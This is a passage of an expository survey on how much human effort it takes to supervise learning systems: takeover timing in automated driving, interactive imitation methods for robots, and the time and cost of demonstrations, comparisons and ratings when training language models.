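Some researchers measure takeover time up to the moment the driver's hands return to the wheel. Liang and colleagues prefer to measure up to the first deliberate input, usually turning the wheel more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10 percent. They note that the time drivers take to return their hands to the wheel hardly varies between situations, perhaps because the movement is a reflex. It is therefore a poor measure of how hard a particular takeover was.

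Neither moment shows that the driver understands the road. *Regaining situational awareness as a user in charge*, a report hosted by the British government, divides this understanding into perceiving what is there, comprehending it and predicting what will happen next. At the roadworks, a driver has to see the cones, work out that the right-hand path ends at a trench, and then foresee that the van behind will also move left. Lu, Happee and de Winter cite research showing that drivers who were looking at something else need about seven seconds to regain this understanding. If such a driver takes over after 2.7 seconds, they drive for about four seconds without fully understanding the road.

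Drivers take even longer to settle after they take over. Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus (2024), in *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving*, combined two simulator experiments in which the car gave drivers five seconds' notice to take over, and until then they could do what they liked. After the takeover, drivers' eyes settled on the road within about two seconds. Their pupils, which widen under mental load, settled after six seconds, their steering after eight and their speed after eight to ten. Their heart rates took more than ten seconds, and their skin conductance, a sign of arousal, hadn't settled when the measurements ended. In three other experiments that they cite, drivers asked to say "stable" when they felt in full control did so after averages of 11.5, 22.7 and 28.7 seconds.

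This affects the data as well as safety. The twelve-second drive past the cones gives the learner 120 records. If the driver has just taken over and needs eight seconds to steer steadily, 80 of those records show unsteady steering, and a learner that copies takeovers will copy that too. A safety driver who has been watching would probably settle sooner. The first few seconds also contain the rescue itself, which is often what the learner most needs, so deleting them isn't an obvious remedy.

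A takeover request can also come too late to be useful. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports road tests in which two cars requested a takeover only about half a second before they left their lane. Almost nobody can respond that fast, so drivers of such cars have to keep watching and decide for themselves when to take over.

### Why DAgger is awkward for people

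DAgger requires the expert to label every state that the learner reaches. In its simplest version, a driver does this by turning a wheel that has no effect on the car. People normally steer by making a small movement, seeing how the car responds and adjusting. Without that response, they have to guess how far they would have turned.

In another version of DAgger, the expert and the learner share control. At every time step, the software carries out the expert's action with probability β and the learner's otherwise. In Kelly and colleagues' experiment, β was 0.85 in the first round and fell by 15 percent after each round, to 0.44 in the fifth. If the software chose between them ten times a second, the expert would keep control for a given full second only 20 percent of the time in the first round (0.85¹⁰) and about three times in 10,000 in the fifth.

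This feels to the driver like a delay in the steering. Kelly and colleagues argue that people respond by changing how they drive, so the learner copies behaviour that the expert would never show in a normal car. They point to pilots, who tend to overcorrect by pushing harder on the controls when they sense that an automatic system has reduced their authority. Raising β gives the driver more control, but at β = 1 the learner never acts, and the method becomes ordinary demonstration, which provides no examples of recovering from the learner's own errors.

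HG-DAgger lets a human driver take full control at any time. The driver watches the learner, takes over by turning the wheel, brings the car back to safety and presses a button to return control. The software records the driver's actions only while the driver is in control, when the steering responds normally. The driver watches for trouble and deals with it instead of labelling every state.

Kelly and colleagues trained one policy on 10,000 records of human driving, then refined it separately with HG-DAgger, DAgger and plain demonstration over five rounds, adding 2,000 records a round. HG-DAgger learned from fewer records than the other two methods, improved more steadily and produced driving that looked more human. Its last round yielded fewer than 2,000 records because the learner could avoid trouble without help. All these comparisons count only records of expert actions, not the time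 the HG-DAgger driver spent watching. HG-DAgger also depends on the driver's ability to spot danger and react quickly, and Kelly and colleagues warn against using it where people can't.

### An assistant that does most of the operating

One way to reduce a person's work in operating the robot is to give some of it to another program. *Easy-IIL* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) requires a single demonstration from a person, who also divides it into stages. An assistant program then finds the same objects in a new scene, works out how they have moved and shifts the demonstrated path to match. For example, if a cup is ten centimetres further left, the path to it moves left too.

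The assistant produces the remaining nine initial demonstrations, and software trains the learner on all ten. In four further rounds, the learner and the assistant take turns at random, and the assistant's share falls from 70 percent to 24 percent. Only the assistant may act close to an object, where errors are most likely. A person watches throughout and takes over if the task is about to fail.

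Ten people tried the method on two simulated tasks, and five of them on two real ones. Each person also used three standard methods, including HG-DAgger, in random order. With Easy-IIL, people performed about a ninth to a tenth as many of the robot's actions, and the trained robots' average success rates stayed within four percentage points of the standard methods'. The raw NASA-TLX scores, compared with those of the least demanding standard method overall, were:

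| Task | Standard method | Easy-IIL |
|---|---|---|
| Basketball into hoop (simulated) | 56.5 | 25.3 |
| Chicken into saucepan (simulated) | 70.3 | 33.4 |
| Cup onto holder (real) | 62.5 | 28.8 |
| Toy duck into cooker (real) | 81.7 | 38.3 |

Workload fell by a little over half, while the number of human actions fell by about nine-tenths. Part of the gap may be the effort of watching, which Easy-IIL doesn't remove, and part may come from the questionnaire, since even people who are only waiting score above zero. The difference between the methods is large and in the same direction in every task. However, with only five people, the statistical test could not reach the reported significance on a single real task, so that result is probably based on several sets of ratings pooled together.

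The saving also depends on having a good assistant. In the simulated tasks, the assistant succeeded 92 and 89 percent of the time by itself, slightly more often than the learner it helped train did after 30 demonstrations. The learner did better than the assistant after 80 demonstrations, succeeding 98 and 94 percent of the time. Easy-IIL therefore suits tasks that a program can already do fairly well from one example. Without such a program, one demonstration is much less useful. A large general-purpose robot model trained on the same demonstration succeeded 22 and 14 percent of the time.

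### Fewer takeovers in each round

I3L still relies on human operators but is designed to make each takeover easier and more useful. When an operator grabs a control arm that is out of line with the robot, the robot may jerk towards the new position. I3L's motorised control arms avoid this by following the learner's movements, so they already match the robot's pose when the operator takes hold. The operator can take over the whole robot by touching a grip. On the household robot, control shifts gradually from the learner's commands to the operator's over two seconds. This prevents sudden movements but brings back a little of the lag that Kelly and colleagues wanted to remove.

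Ai and colleagues compared two ways of improving a partly trained learner. One added 100 demonstrations. The other added 100 episodes in which the robot worked by itself and an operator took over when necessary, with retraining after every 25 episodes. Across eight tasks, average success rose from 25.6 percent to 58.3 percent with demonstrations and to 93.9 percent with takeovers. In the two simulated tasks, a person decided when to intervene but a program carried out the motion. On the six tasks with real robots and human operators, average success rose from 19 percent to 63 percent with demonstrations and to 95 percent with takeovers.

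The number of takeovers per episode fell by 63 percent between the first round and the fourth, and the time under human control by 72 percent. To see whether this depends on the operator, Ai and colleagues had three people with different amounts of experience train a robot to hang up a mug, over three rounds of 25 episodes each. They reported the cumulative share of the time that each operator was in control. Because a cumulative share includes the hard first round, it understates the later improvement. If all rounds were equally long, the average for the last two would be:

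| Operator | First round | All three rounds | Last two rounds (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 16.1% | 11.8% | about 10% |
| Second | 34.6% | 19.9% | about 13% |
| Third | 16.4% | 14.7% | about 14% |

The second operator began by intervening twice as much as the others but ended up close to their level. A falling share could mean that the robot improved, or that the operators became more tolerant or less attentive. The high success rates in the main experiment make improvement the more likely explanation. Three people and one 23-second task are limited evidence of how operators differ.

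The operators also had to watch whenever they weren't in control, and Ai and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure this time. In the main experiment, 100 demonstrations of hanging the mug raised success by 44 percentage points, and 100 episodes with takeovers raised it by 68. Each set lasts about 38 minutes, excluding resets. If operators were in control for 12 to 20 percent of the time during the takeover episodes, as in the three-person study, they operated the robot for only five to eight minutes. By this rough calculation, takeovers gained about 8 to 13 times as much as demonstrations per minute of operating, but only 1.5 times as much per minute of attention. A company that pays for the operator's whole hour will therefore save far less than the first figure suggests.

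The time a person spends watching the robot produces useful training data in some tasks but not in others. The best learner in I3L discarded everything the robot did without help. Ai and colleagues also tried training on all of it. In a simulated fridge task, the success rate was 88 percent with this data and 90 percent without it. In a task with strawberries, it was 11 percent with the data and 93 percent without it, probably because the learner copied its own mistakes. Expert Intervention Learning also uses the periods when the person doesn't intervene, but it treats the robot's behaviour then as acceptable without copying it.

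### When a demonstration is a poor purchase

Demonstrations are most valuable at the start, when the learner can't yet do anything worth correcting and has no good option to offer. They lose value once the learner can do most of the task, because most of each full run covers parts it has already mastered. In the simulated fridge task, adding 100 demonstrations lowered success from 40 to 30 percent. A program produced those demonstrations, so human tiredness and lack of skill can't explain the drop.

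A weak demonstrator wastes effort through failed runs and through flawed runs that look successful and go into the training data. With runs of 83 seconds and resets of a minute, a demonstrator who succeeds 80 percent of the time needs about three minutes for each usable run. If fatigue lowers the success rate to 40 percent, each takes about six. Flawed runs are harder to notice. The demonstrators in the peg task did what the experimenters requested, and only a measure of what the robot could copy showed that the motions were unsuitable. Zhang, Tang and colleagues warn that fatigue can also spoil data in this way, which is plausible, but they didn't test it. A designer can check by training one learner on runs from the first hour of a shift and another on the same number from the last hour.

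Takeovers require skill at short notice. *Highly automated driving* examines which drivers avoid a collision after taking over, and finds that working memory matters most, followed by hand-eye coordination and driving experience. A person who demonstrates carefully when given time to prepare and repeat a run can still be a poor choice for takeovers.

Judging a task takes less skill than performing it. A novice who can't steer a robot's gripper into a mug's handle can often see which of two attempts came closer, and an operator too tired to drive a path smoothly may still be able to choose one. Having such people choose instead of demonstrate protects the quality of the data, provided that the learner can offer at least one acceptable option. Switching a tired operator to monitoring is riskier, because the operator would then have to notice errors and take over without being warned.

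## Direct comparisons of choosing, rating, correcting and demonstrating

A task that takes less skill doesn't necessarily take less effort. In the few studies where people tried several kinds of input on the same task, demonstrating was sometimes quicker than choosing, and more popular. The clearest advantage of choosing is that it spares people physical work. Still, researchers often assume that choosing takes both less skill and less effort than demonstrating. Bıyık and colleagues call learning from preferences a "more user-friendly alternative" to learning from demonstrations, and Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, describe preference queries as a "low-effort channel".

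### Four kinds of input on two tasks

Koppol and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, with 144 people whom they recruited online. Half of them worked on landing a simulated spacecraft upright between two flags, and the other half on captioning photographs. Everyone used four kinds of input:

| Input | Lander task | Caption task |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrating | Fly the lander with four keyboard commands | Type a one-word caption |
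| Rating | Give a video of a flight a thumbs up or down | Give a caption a thumbs up or down |
| Choosing | Pick the better of two videos | Pick the better of two captions |
| Marking | Select the best part of a flight with a slider | Select the parts of the photograph that best justify the caption |

Each person answered five questions with each kind of input, after an example and some practice. Equal numbers of people used the inputs in each of the 24 possible orders. While answering, they pressed a key whenever a circle on the screen turned pink. They said how confident they were in each answer, rated their mental effort after each set of five, and ranked the four kinds of input at the end.

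Koppol and colleagues expected effort to rise with the number of possible answers. A thumbs up or down has two, and so does a choice between two videos. A flight with only ten moments at which the pilot picks one of four commands has 4¹⁰, or more than a million, so demonstrating should have been by far the hardest. Instead, marking was:

| Measure | Lander task | Caption task |
|---|---|---|
| Rated mental effort | Highest for marking; higher for choosing than for rating | Highest for marking |
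| Time per answer | Longest for marking; longer for choosing than for demonstrating or rating | Longest for marking |
| Reactions to the circle | Slower when demonstrating than when rating | Fastest when marking |
| Confidence in each answer | Higher for demonstrating and rating than for choosing and marking | Highest for demonstrating, then rating |
| Order of preference | Demonstrating, choosing, rating, marking | Rating, choosing, demonstrating, marking |

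Apart from the orders of preference, which come from a tally of people's rankings, the table lists only statistically significant differences.

In both tasks, people also found marking the most frustrating, the most needlessly complex and the hardest to use. Marking a flight means reviewing all of it, deciding what "best" means and placing both ends of the slider. Half of the flights people saw had failed, and it's hard to choose the best part of a failed flight.

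Koppol and colleagues suggest that demonstrating was easier than they had expected because people take mental shortcuts. Someone flying the lander sees it tilting and presses the key that straightens it, without considering a million possible flights. The number of possible answers is therefore a good guide to how much a learner could gain from an answer, but a poor one for judging how hard it is for a person to produce.

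### Interpreting the conflicting measures

In the lander task, people reacted more slowly to the circle when demonstrating than when rating, which suggests that demonstrating left them less spare attention from moment to moment. This makes sense because the lander keeps falling while the pilot looks at the circle, whereas someone rating a video can replay it. Having their fingers on the flight keys may also have delayed people's responses without adding any mental effort. People did not report significantly more effort when demonstrating than when rating.

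Choosing between videos took longer than demonstrating, but neither effort ratings nor reaction times differed significantly between the two. The study therefore gives no support to the idea that choosing is easier, though it doesn't establish that choosing is harder. A company paying by the hour has reason to prefer demonstrations here. A designer whose supervisors must also monitor something else has more reason to worry about the slow reactions.

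The caption task shows that a single measure of effort can be misleading. People reacted fastest to the circle when marking, although they rated marking the most effortful. They also spent the longest on marking, which Koppol and colleagues suggest gave them more opportunities to respond to the circle. A photograph doesn't change while the person looks away, so they can react quickly without missing anything. The slow robot arm in the earlier example had the same effect on reaction times.

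Preference is also a poor guide to effort. People in the lander task preferred choosing to rating, although they had reported that choosing took more mental effort. Flying a lander is also a game, which may help explain why they ranked demonstrating first.

There are good reasons not to generalise too far from the result for demonstrating. Koppol and colleagues deliberately used the simplest version of each input. Four keyboard commands are far easier to learn than the controls for the household robot in I3L, and typing a single word is barely a demonstration. They also judged performance by people's speed and confidence rather than by training a learner on their answers, so a pilot who crashed could still score well by being quick and confident. Finally, the paper's test statistics for the effort ratings are so close to zero that they would mean there was no difference, but they are probably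 misplaced p-values.

### Rating is quicker than choosing

A second comparison supports the finding that rating takes less effort than choosing. In *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), 20 people trained simulated bodies to run, swim or do a backflip. Each person spent 30 minutes rating one- or two-second clips as good or bad and 30 minutes choosing between pairs of such clips. The two sessions were in random order, with a break between them.

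People took 4.3 seconds on average to rate a clip and 6.9 seconds to choose between two. They also found choosing more demanding. For the running task, choosing took more than twice as long as rating, mainly because the clips in a pair were often very similar. Given the same amount of human time, learners trained on ratings did about as well as those trained on choices, or better. People liked the two methods equally, though one participant preferred choosing because it was more challenging.

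The advantage of rating probably shrinks as the learner improves. If half of the clips are good, ratings can provide up to one bit each, or 14 bits a minute. If 95 percent are good, ratings are mostly predictable and provide only about 0.29 bits each, or four bits a minute. Choices between two good clips can still provide up to one bit each, or 8.7 bits a minute. On these figures, choosing overtakes rating once about 85 percent of clips are good. This assumes that people can still tell the clips apart and choose at the same speed, which the running task gives reason to doubt.

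### Choosing compared with guiding an arm by hand

Merker and colleagues compared choosing and demonstrating more directly, using data from two of their own studies. In both, a robot arm was learning to carry a mug of coffee across a table. It had to keep the mug upright and close to the table, and stay away from a laptop and a person. It had already learned from demonstrations that put too little emphasis on one of these aims, such as staying away from the laptop.

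In the earlier study, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, had 12 people teach a real arm by pushing it through the motion. In the later study, a different group of 12 people watched pairs of simulated motions side by side and chose the better one. The researchers compared workload on the NASA-TLX between people in each study who had been told which aim the robot was uncertain about. The intervals in this table are calculated from the test results that they report:

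| Score out of 100 | Choosing | Demonstrating | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical demand | 3.8 | 31.7 | 27.9 | 12 to 43 |
| Overall workload | 17.4 | 24.2 | 6.8 | −4 to 18 |
| Workload without physical demand | 20.1 | 22.7 | 2.6 | −9 to 15 |

Choosing clearly took less physical work. Physical demand is one of six scales, but it accounts for about two-thirds of the difference in overall workload. The remaining difference is small enough to be due to chance. Merker and colleagues conclude that choosing removes the physical effort of guiding an arm, and they found no evidence that it adds mental work.

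The study's intervals are too wide to show whether choosing also takes less mental work. On the non-physical scales, demonstrating could plausibly be anywhere from nine points easier than choosing to 15 points harder. A study with separate groups and ratings this varied would need about 55 people in each group even to detect a true difference of 6.8 points in overall workload.

The two groups also did different amounts of work. The demonstration group guided the arm through six runs of about 17 seconds each, or about 100 seconds in total, plus practice. The choice group answered 20 questions before rating their workload, which would take the same time only if they spent five seconds on each. A fairer comparison would have people use each method until the robot had learned equally well, then rate the workload of the whole session.

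### Telling people what to look at

The same studies suggest that a sentence of explanation can matter as much as the kind of input. Before some sets of choices, the interface displayed the aim the robot was uncertain about and an instruction to focus on it. Everyone made choices both with and without this explanation.

When people chose between videos without an explanation, their average workload was 24.7 with one way of selecting questions and 25.1 with another. With an explanation, the averages fell to 17.6 and 17.2. People also found the questions easier to answer, and the robot learned more from the answers. Choosing without an explanation took about as much effort as demonstrating with one, so replacing demonstrations with unexplained pairs of videos may not make the supervisor's job easier.

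Explanations helped people less when they were demonstrating. In the earlier study, average workload was 28.1 when the robot only requested a demonstration and 25.6 when it also named the aim, a difference that could be due to chance. (The later paper reports 24.2 for the same explained demonstrations, perhaps because the earlier figure comes from a statistical model that allows for the order of conditions.) Merker and colleagues point out that people had to push the arm across the table with or without an explanation. Someone carrying the mug still has to manage its height when the question is about the laptop, while someone comparing two videos can ignore the height.

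Explanations also have drawbacks. When people demonstrated with one aim in mind, their behaviour on the other aims became more variable. Some took "distance to the laptop" to mean a safe working distance, while others kept the arm as far away as possible. One person who made choices wasn't sure how much weight to give the named aim, and another liked balancing all of them. People didn't significantly prefer having the explanation. The explanations in these studies were always correct, whereas a real learner may wrongly identify what it has yet to learn.

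Changing how the learner selected its questions improved learning significantly without affecting workload. The better method discarded what the learner had inferred about the neglected aim from the flawed demonstrations, so the questions concentrated on that aim. This is one of the few improvements in the field that seems to take no extra effort from the supervisor.

### The missing evidence on corrections

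No one in these studies made a correction in the strict sense. Koppol and colleagues group marking with corrections because both require finding a particular part of the behaviour, but a correction also requires knowing what to do instead. The high ratings for marking are therefore evidence that corrections may also be demanding. This evidence is weak, because dragging a path away from an obstacle may be more natural than bracketing the best part of a flight.

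The closest test is a condition in the earlier study by Merker and colleagues, in which the robot first carried out the motion it had learned and the person then demonstrated a better one. One participant liked being able to make the "smallest perturbation to an existing trajectory". Yet the average workload was 28.3, almost the same as when people demonstrated without seeing the robot's attempt, and people often misidentified which aim the robot was neglecting. Corrections may save effort only if the learner helps the supervisor find the fault as well as fix it.

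### Effort varies widely within each kind of input

Merker and colleagues compared choosing with only one way of demonstrating. In *DexDirect* (2026), people reported about a third less workload when guiding an arm directly than when using one remote-control method, and about half less than when using another. Moving the arm took physical work, but people did not have to work out how their own movements would translate into the robot's. A comparison with remote control might therefore have favoured choosing more strongly, and on mental effort too.

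Workload also depends on the task. In *Scaling Robot Supervision to Hundreds of Hours with RoboTurk* (2019), people demonstrated three tasks by remote control and rated each on the six NASA-TLX scales. Their total workload was 51.5 for laying out laundry, 53.9 for finding an object and 76.9 for stacking a tower. If each scale runs from 0 to 20, these totals convert to about 43 out of 100 for laundry and 64 for stacking. That 21-point gap is three times the difference between choosing and demonstrating in the mug task.

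The effort of choosing varies just as much. In *Vibrotactile Preference Learning* (2026), people compared 40 pairs of vibrations to find the ones they liked. This took just under 13 minutes, or 19 seconds per comparison, and caused very little frustration. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (Shankar, Ding and Gao, 2026), ten adults with paralysis compared videos of a robot preparing a meal. They completed about 41 comparisons before the researchers stopped them at 30 minutes, and found the work severely tiring. Completing all 153 comparisons at that speed would have taken almost two hours.

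These participants rated choosing as harder than describing their likes and dislikes in their own words. The descriptions took about six minutes, and a questionnaire about the robot's settings took about four. The study had no demonstrations, and many of the participants would have found it difficult or impossible to guide a robot arm by hand. So physical limitations can rule out demonstrating without making choosing easy. The comparison also puts choosing at a disadvantage, because software that selected informative pairs wouldn't have needed all 153 pairs. Shankar and colleagues argue that choosing would still be too much work for these users even with the best such software.

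### Choosing can take longer because of the software

The ease of choosing also depends on how long people wait for the next question. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), 15 people trained a robot arm to reach a goal without hitting a block. They gave one system five demonstrations by keyboard, and gave the other one demonstration and answers to 15 preference queries. The researchers chose these numbers because, in simulation, the learner inferred a user's reward function about equally well from either combination.

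Many people struggled to control the arm, and one wrote that the demonstration system was difficult for someone who wasn't "kinetically gifted". Yet people didn't rate the system with choices as significantly easier. Its software took about 45 seconds to generate each question, which added up to 11 minutes of waiting, and some of the questions were hard to understand. People still preferred the system with choices overall and thought it trained the better robot, so their preference may have had more to do with the result than with the effort.

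The figures also give a rough way to calculate when choosing saves time. If 15 choices replace four demonstrations, each demonstration is worth 3.75 choices. Choosing then takes less time when

3.75 × (w + c) < (d + r) / p,

where w is the wait for a question and c is the time to answer it. As before, d is the length of a demonstration, r is the time to reset the scene and p is the share of runs that succeed.

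Suppose that each answer takes ten seconds. With a 45-second wait, choosing saves time only if a usable demonstration takes more than 206 seconds. If faster software cuts the wait to one second, the threshold falls to 41 seconds. In the earlier household robot example, a usable demonstration took about three minutes, so demonstrating would be slightly faster than choosing with the slow software and much slower with the fast software. For the mug task, with 17-second demonstrations and quick resets, demonstrating would be faster with either.

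The exchange rate of 3.75 choices per demonstration comes from one task and a simulated user, so a designer would have to measure it again. It should be lower when people demonstrate badly, because each demonstration is then worth fewer choices. The calculation also counts only time, so following it would lead to too many demonstrations when demonstrating is physically tiring.

### No comparison with monitoring

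None of these studies had a condition in which people only watched, so they test the assumed order of choosing and demonstrating but not whether monitoring takes the least effort. Comparing scores across studies won't settle this, because workload scores are relative and the tasks differ. The nine Tesla test drivers in the study by Heikoop and colleagues had an average workload of 19, close to the 17.4 for choosing in the mug task, but they supervised a real car for about an hour.

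For cars, there is little evidence even on how choosing compares with driving. *Evaluation of Teleoperation Concepts to solve Automated Vehicle Disengagements* (2024) found no comprehensive comparison of the ways a remote operator can help a car, so it compared them in an expert workshop. Experts can judge which concept suits which situation, but their judgments don't measure the effort of an operator's eight-hour shift.

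Short sessions of five questions or six demonstrations also can't show how quickly people tire. Pushing a robot arm and comparing similar videos are both likely to get harder with repetition. One person in the study by Shankar and colleagues was so tired after the comparisons that their effort and frustration ratings for the next method rose too. With only ten participants, that one person's ratings were enough to reverse the order of two averages.

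A better study would have the same people monitor, choose and demonstrate, doing each task for at least an hour on a separate day. It would plant errors to check that people were really monitoring, and train a learner on the data from each session.

### When demonstrating is easier

Until someone runs such a study, the existing evidence suggests the following conditions. Most come from comparing different studies, so they are best treated as predictions to test in a pilot:

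| Condition | Favours demonstrating | Favours choosing |
|---|---|---|
| Controls | Familiar, or easy to learn in minutes | Unfamiliar, or with many parts to coordinate |
| Physical work | Short and light | Heavy, repeated often, or beyond the person's abilities |
| Options | Long videos, or behaviours that look alike | Differences that people can see at a glance |
| Guidance | The person knows how to do the task but not what to compare | The learner can name what the person should compare |
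| Delays | Slow questions and quick resets | Quick questions and slow resets |
| Failed attempts | Harmless | Dangerous or expensive |

At the same roadworks, demonstrating may be easier for one person and choosing for another. Demonstrating is probably easier for someone already sitting in the driver's seat, who knows the controls and needs twelve seconds to drive past the cones. Watching two twelve-second videos of the car, one after the other, would take twenty-four seconds, plus the time to compare them. A remote worker who sees both paths drawn on a single image can compare them in a second or two, so choosing is probably much easier, as long as one of the paths avoids the trench. To demonstrate, this worker would have to do the entire driving task while physically disconnected from the car, which *Should Teleoperation Be like Driving in a Car?* (2024) describes as demanding and prone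 to error.

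## Effort in supervising language models and software agents

A language model produces text, so its supervisor mostly reads. In a preference query, the supervisor chooses the better of two answers. In a demonstration, the supervisor writes an answer for the model to copy, and in a correction, the supervisor rewrites part of the model's own answer. Monitoring applies mainly to software agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by running commands, editing files and using websites. A supervisor can watch an agent work and interrupt it, or the agent can ask permission before a step. Approving a step resembles selecting from several actions, except that the agent proposes only one, which the supervisor can accept or refuse. None of this takes much physical work, so the differences in effort are mostly in time and attention.

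### Time and pay for one judgment

Average times for judging text range from about a minute to more than an hour. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026), 32 trained people compared two possible replies in a short conversation. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023), people compared short summaries. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) used long answers to deliberately difficult questions about a document. In *CQA-Eval* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025), six physicians rated single answers to patients' questions. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), experienced professionals from 44 occupations compared finished work such as spreadsheets and slide decks.

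| What the supervisor judges | Average time |
|---|---|
| Two replies in a short conversation (He and colleagues) | 57 seconds |
| Two short summaries (*Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*) | 62 seconds |
| One answer to a patient (Bologna and colleagues) | 239 seconds |
| Two long answers about a document (CH-Wang and colleagues) | 419 seconds |
| Two or more pieces of professional work (Patwardhan and colleagues) | More than an hour |

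Much of the spread comes from the amount of material, since a single professional task could come with up to 17 reference files. Checking also takes time. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) required people to use a search engine when a choice depended on facts, and to have a language model run any code to see whether it worked. The rules for cleaning the data also affect the reported times. He and colleagues removed every pause longer than 30 seconds. Some of those pauses may have been time spent reading without touching the mouse, so the 57-second figure could be too low. The study of short summaries counted only times between 20 seconds and seven minutes.

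Pay depends on expertise as well as time. De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, paid $3 for a tutorial and ten comparisons, or at most 30 cents per comparison. The physicians earned $25 an hour, so each rated answer cost about $1.66.

De Langis and colleagues also measured how people read before they choose. They blurred the text and had 300 people uncover it with the mouse, to record where they were reading. A question and its two answers averaged 356 words, and people spent about a third of a second on each word of the answers. At that speed, reading the question and both answers would take nearly two minutes. The supervisors studied by He and colleagues took half as long with conversations from the same public collection. The blurring slows people down, but people also skipped words, especially towards the end of an answer and in the answer they rejected.

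Skipping part of an answer is often sensible, since the first sentence can be enough to show that the answer is bad, and people who read less were no more likely to disagree with others. But agreement is a weak test of whether they missed something, because two people chose the same answer only 59 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50 percent. A supervisor who stops halfway will miss any error that comes later.

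Slower judgments weren't better. People who disagreed with each other had read slightly more slowly and switched between the two answers more often. A long response time may therefore indicate that the choice was close rather than that the supervisor was careful.

### When extra feedback is cheap

Once a supervisor has read two long answers, giving detailed feedback on them can take little extra time. CH-Wang and colleagues had people highlight the passages they liked and disliked, tick reasons from a list, and then choose the better answer. This took 455 seconds per pair, 9 percent longer than the 419 seconds for choosing alone.

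The extra 36 seconds is too little time to make about ten highlights and 40 ticks. People were probably already looking for faults in order to choose, and marking them may have made the final choice quicker. The researchers likewise suggest that the marking added little time because comparing the answers was already difficult.

A language model then rewrote each answer, fixing one disliked passage at a time. Each new version and the one before it form a training pair in which the newer version counts as better. With 4.7 disliked passages per answer, a marked comparison of two answers yields 1 + 4.7 + 4.7 = 10.4 pairs, while a plain comparison yields one. Marked comparisons therefore take 44 seconds of human time per pair, compared with 419 seconds for plain ones.

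Judges compared the trained models' answers, and the researchers converted the results into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. The model trained on plain comparisons scored 1465. The model trained on all the step-by-step rewrites, which supplied ten times as many pairs, scored 1634, which means that it would beat the first model about 73 percent of the time. When the researchers cut the rewrites to the same number of pairs as the plain comparisons, the score was still 1620. Nearly all of the gain therefore came from using pairs that differed in one clear respect, rather than from having more pairs. The size of the gain is uncertain, since the 95 percent interval for the 169-point difference runs from 4 to 247.

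Extra feedback takes a lot of time when people have to go through the material again. In a study by He and colleagues, people watched a replay of each judgment and explained it aloud, which took another 275 to 309 seconds, about five times as long as the judgment. The explanations improved a language model's predictions of that person's other choices by only 1.6 percentage points for judgments of harmlessness and 3.6 for helpfulness. Recording clicks and mouse movements took no extra human time, but adding these recordings made the predictions worse. A person could make about six unexplained judgments in the time needed for one explained judgment, but the additional judgments might not have helped, because the predictions stopped improving after about four examples.

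Giving feedback on every part of an answer also takes a lot of time. When Bologna and colleagues had physicians rate six sentences instead of the whole answer, the average time rose from 239 to 460 seconds. Physicians rated each sentence for correctness, relevance and whether it mentioned risks, so they gave 18 ratings instead of three. On a seven-point version of the NASA-TLX, they rated this as more mentally demanding (4.5 versus 4.0) but less frustrating (1.5 versus 2.5). With only six physicians, these differences are at most suggestive.

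The extra time produced better data on only some questions. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the physicians' agreement rose from 0.74 to 0.90 for correctness but fell from 0.71 to 0.32 for relevance. A person can check a fact within one sentence, but relevance often depends on the rest of the answer. Rating three sentences instead of six gave similar results and took about as long as rating the whole answer.

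The supervisors in CH-Wang and colleagues' study marked a passage only when they had something to say about it, while the physicians had to respond to every sentence they were shown. Marking only some passages adds little work beyond reading, but the supervisor may have skipped the unmarked ones.

### Writing an answer instead of choosing one

Writing a demonstration takes longer than making a comparison on every text task for which both times are available. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, people took 62 seconds to compare two summaries and 196 seconds to write an ideal one. Writing feedback on a summary took 183 seconds, although the feedback was half as long as a written summary. Most of that time probably went into working out what to say.

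Brief comments can be faster. For *Help Me Write a Story* (2025), people judged a model's advice about a piece of fiction and added comments averaging 57 characters, in a median time of 82 seconds. They could write "n/a" if they saw nothing wrong.

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) counts reading time separately from the time spent writing or comparing summaries. People took an estimated 2.5 minutes to read a passage, then 4 minutes to write a summary or 1.5 minutes to compare two. Including reading, a single comparison therefore took 4 minutes, and a demonstration, meaning a written summary, took 6.5 minutes.

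If a person makes three comparisons after one reading, each should take 2.3 minutes, a time saving like the one from making several judgments about one pair of robot videos. The measured time was lower, at 1.8 minutes, perhaps because the three comparisons involved only three summaries. This overlap also reduces the information from the three answers to at most 2.6 bits in total, instead of three, because three summaries have only six possible orders.

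| Task | Choosing | Writing | Writing divided by choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short summary | 62 seconds | 196 seconds | 3.2 |
| Book passage, one comparison per reading | 4 minutes | 6.5 minutes | 1.6 |
| Book passage, three comparisons per reading | 1.8 minutes | 6.5 minutes | 3.6 |
| Professional work in GDPval | More than 1 hour | 7 hours | Less than 7 |

These results differ from those of the simulated spacecraft task, in which people took longer to choose between two videos than to fly the lander. A video takes as long to watch as the flight took, whereas people read much faster than they write. They can also stop reading as soon as one answer is clearly worse. But these results measure only time, and an hour of comparing similar answers could be as tiring as an hour of writing.

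Written examples and comparisons differ less in price than in the time they take. *Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) cites $0.50 to $1.00 for a written example and $0.67 for a comparison. These figures come from different projects, so they don't show that the two cost the same for one task.

A written summary contains far more information than a comparison, potentially thousands of bits. Even so, researchers on the book project found that training on comparisons had an advantage, which grew when they counted human time. Raghavendra and colleagues found that the value of a demonstration depends on what the model can already do. Training on demonstrations alone worked best with fewer than 1,000 examples. With more, the best mixtures usually contained more comparisons, but leaving out demonstrations worked badly for mathematics. The untrained model often gave an answer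 with no working, and comparisons alone did little to teach it the required step-by-step format.

### Correcting and reviewing an agent's work

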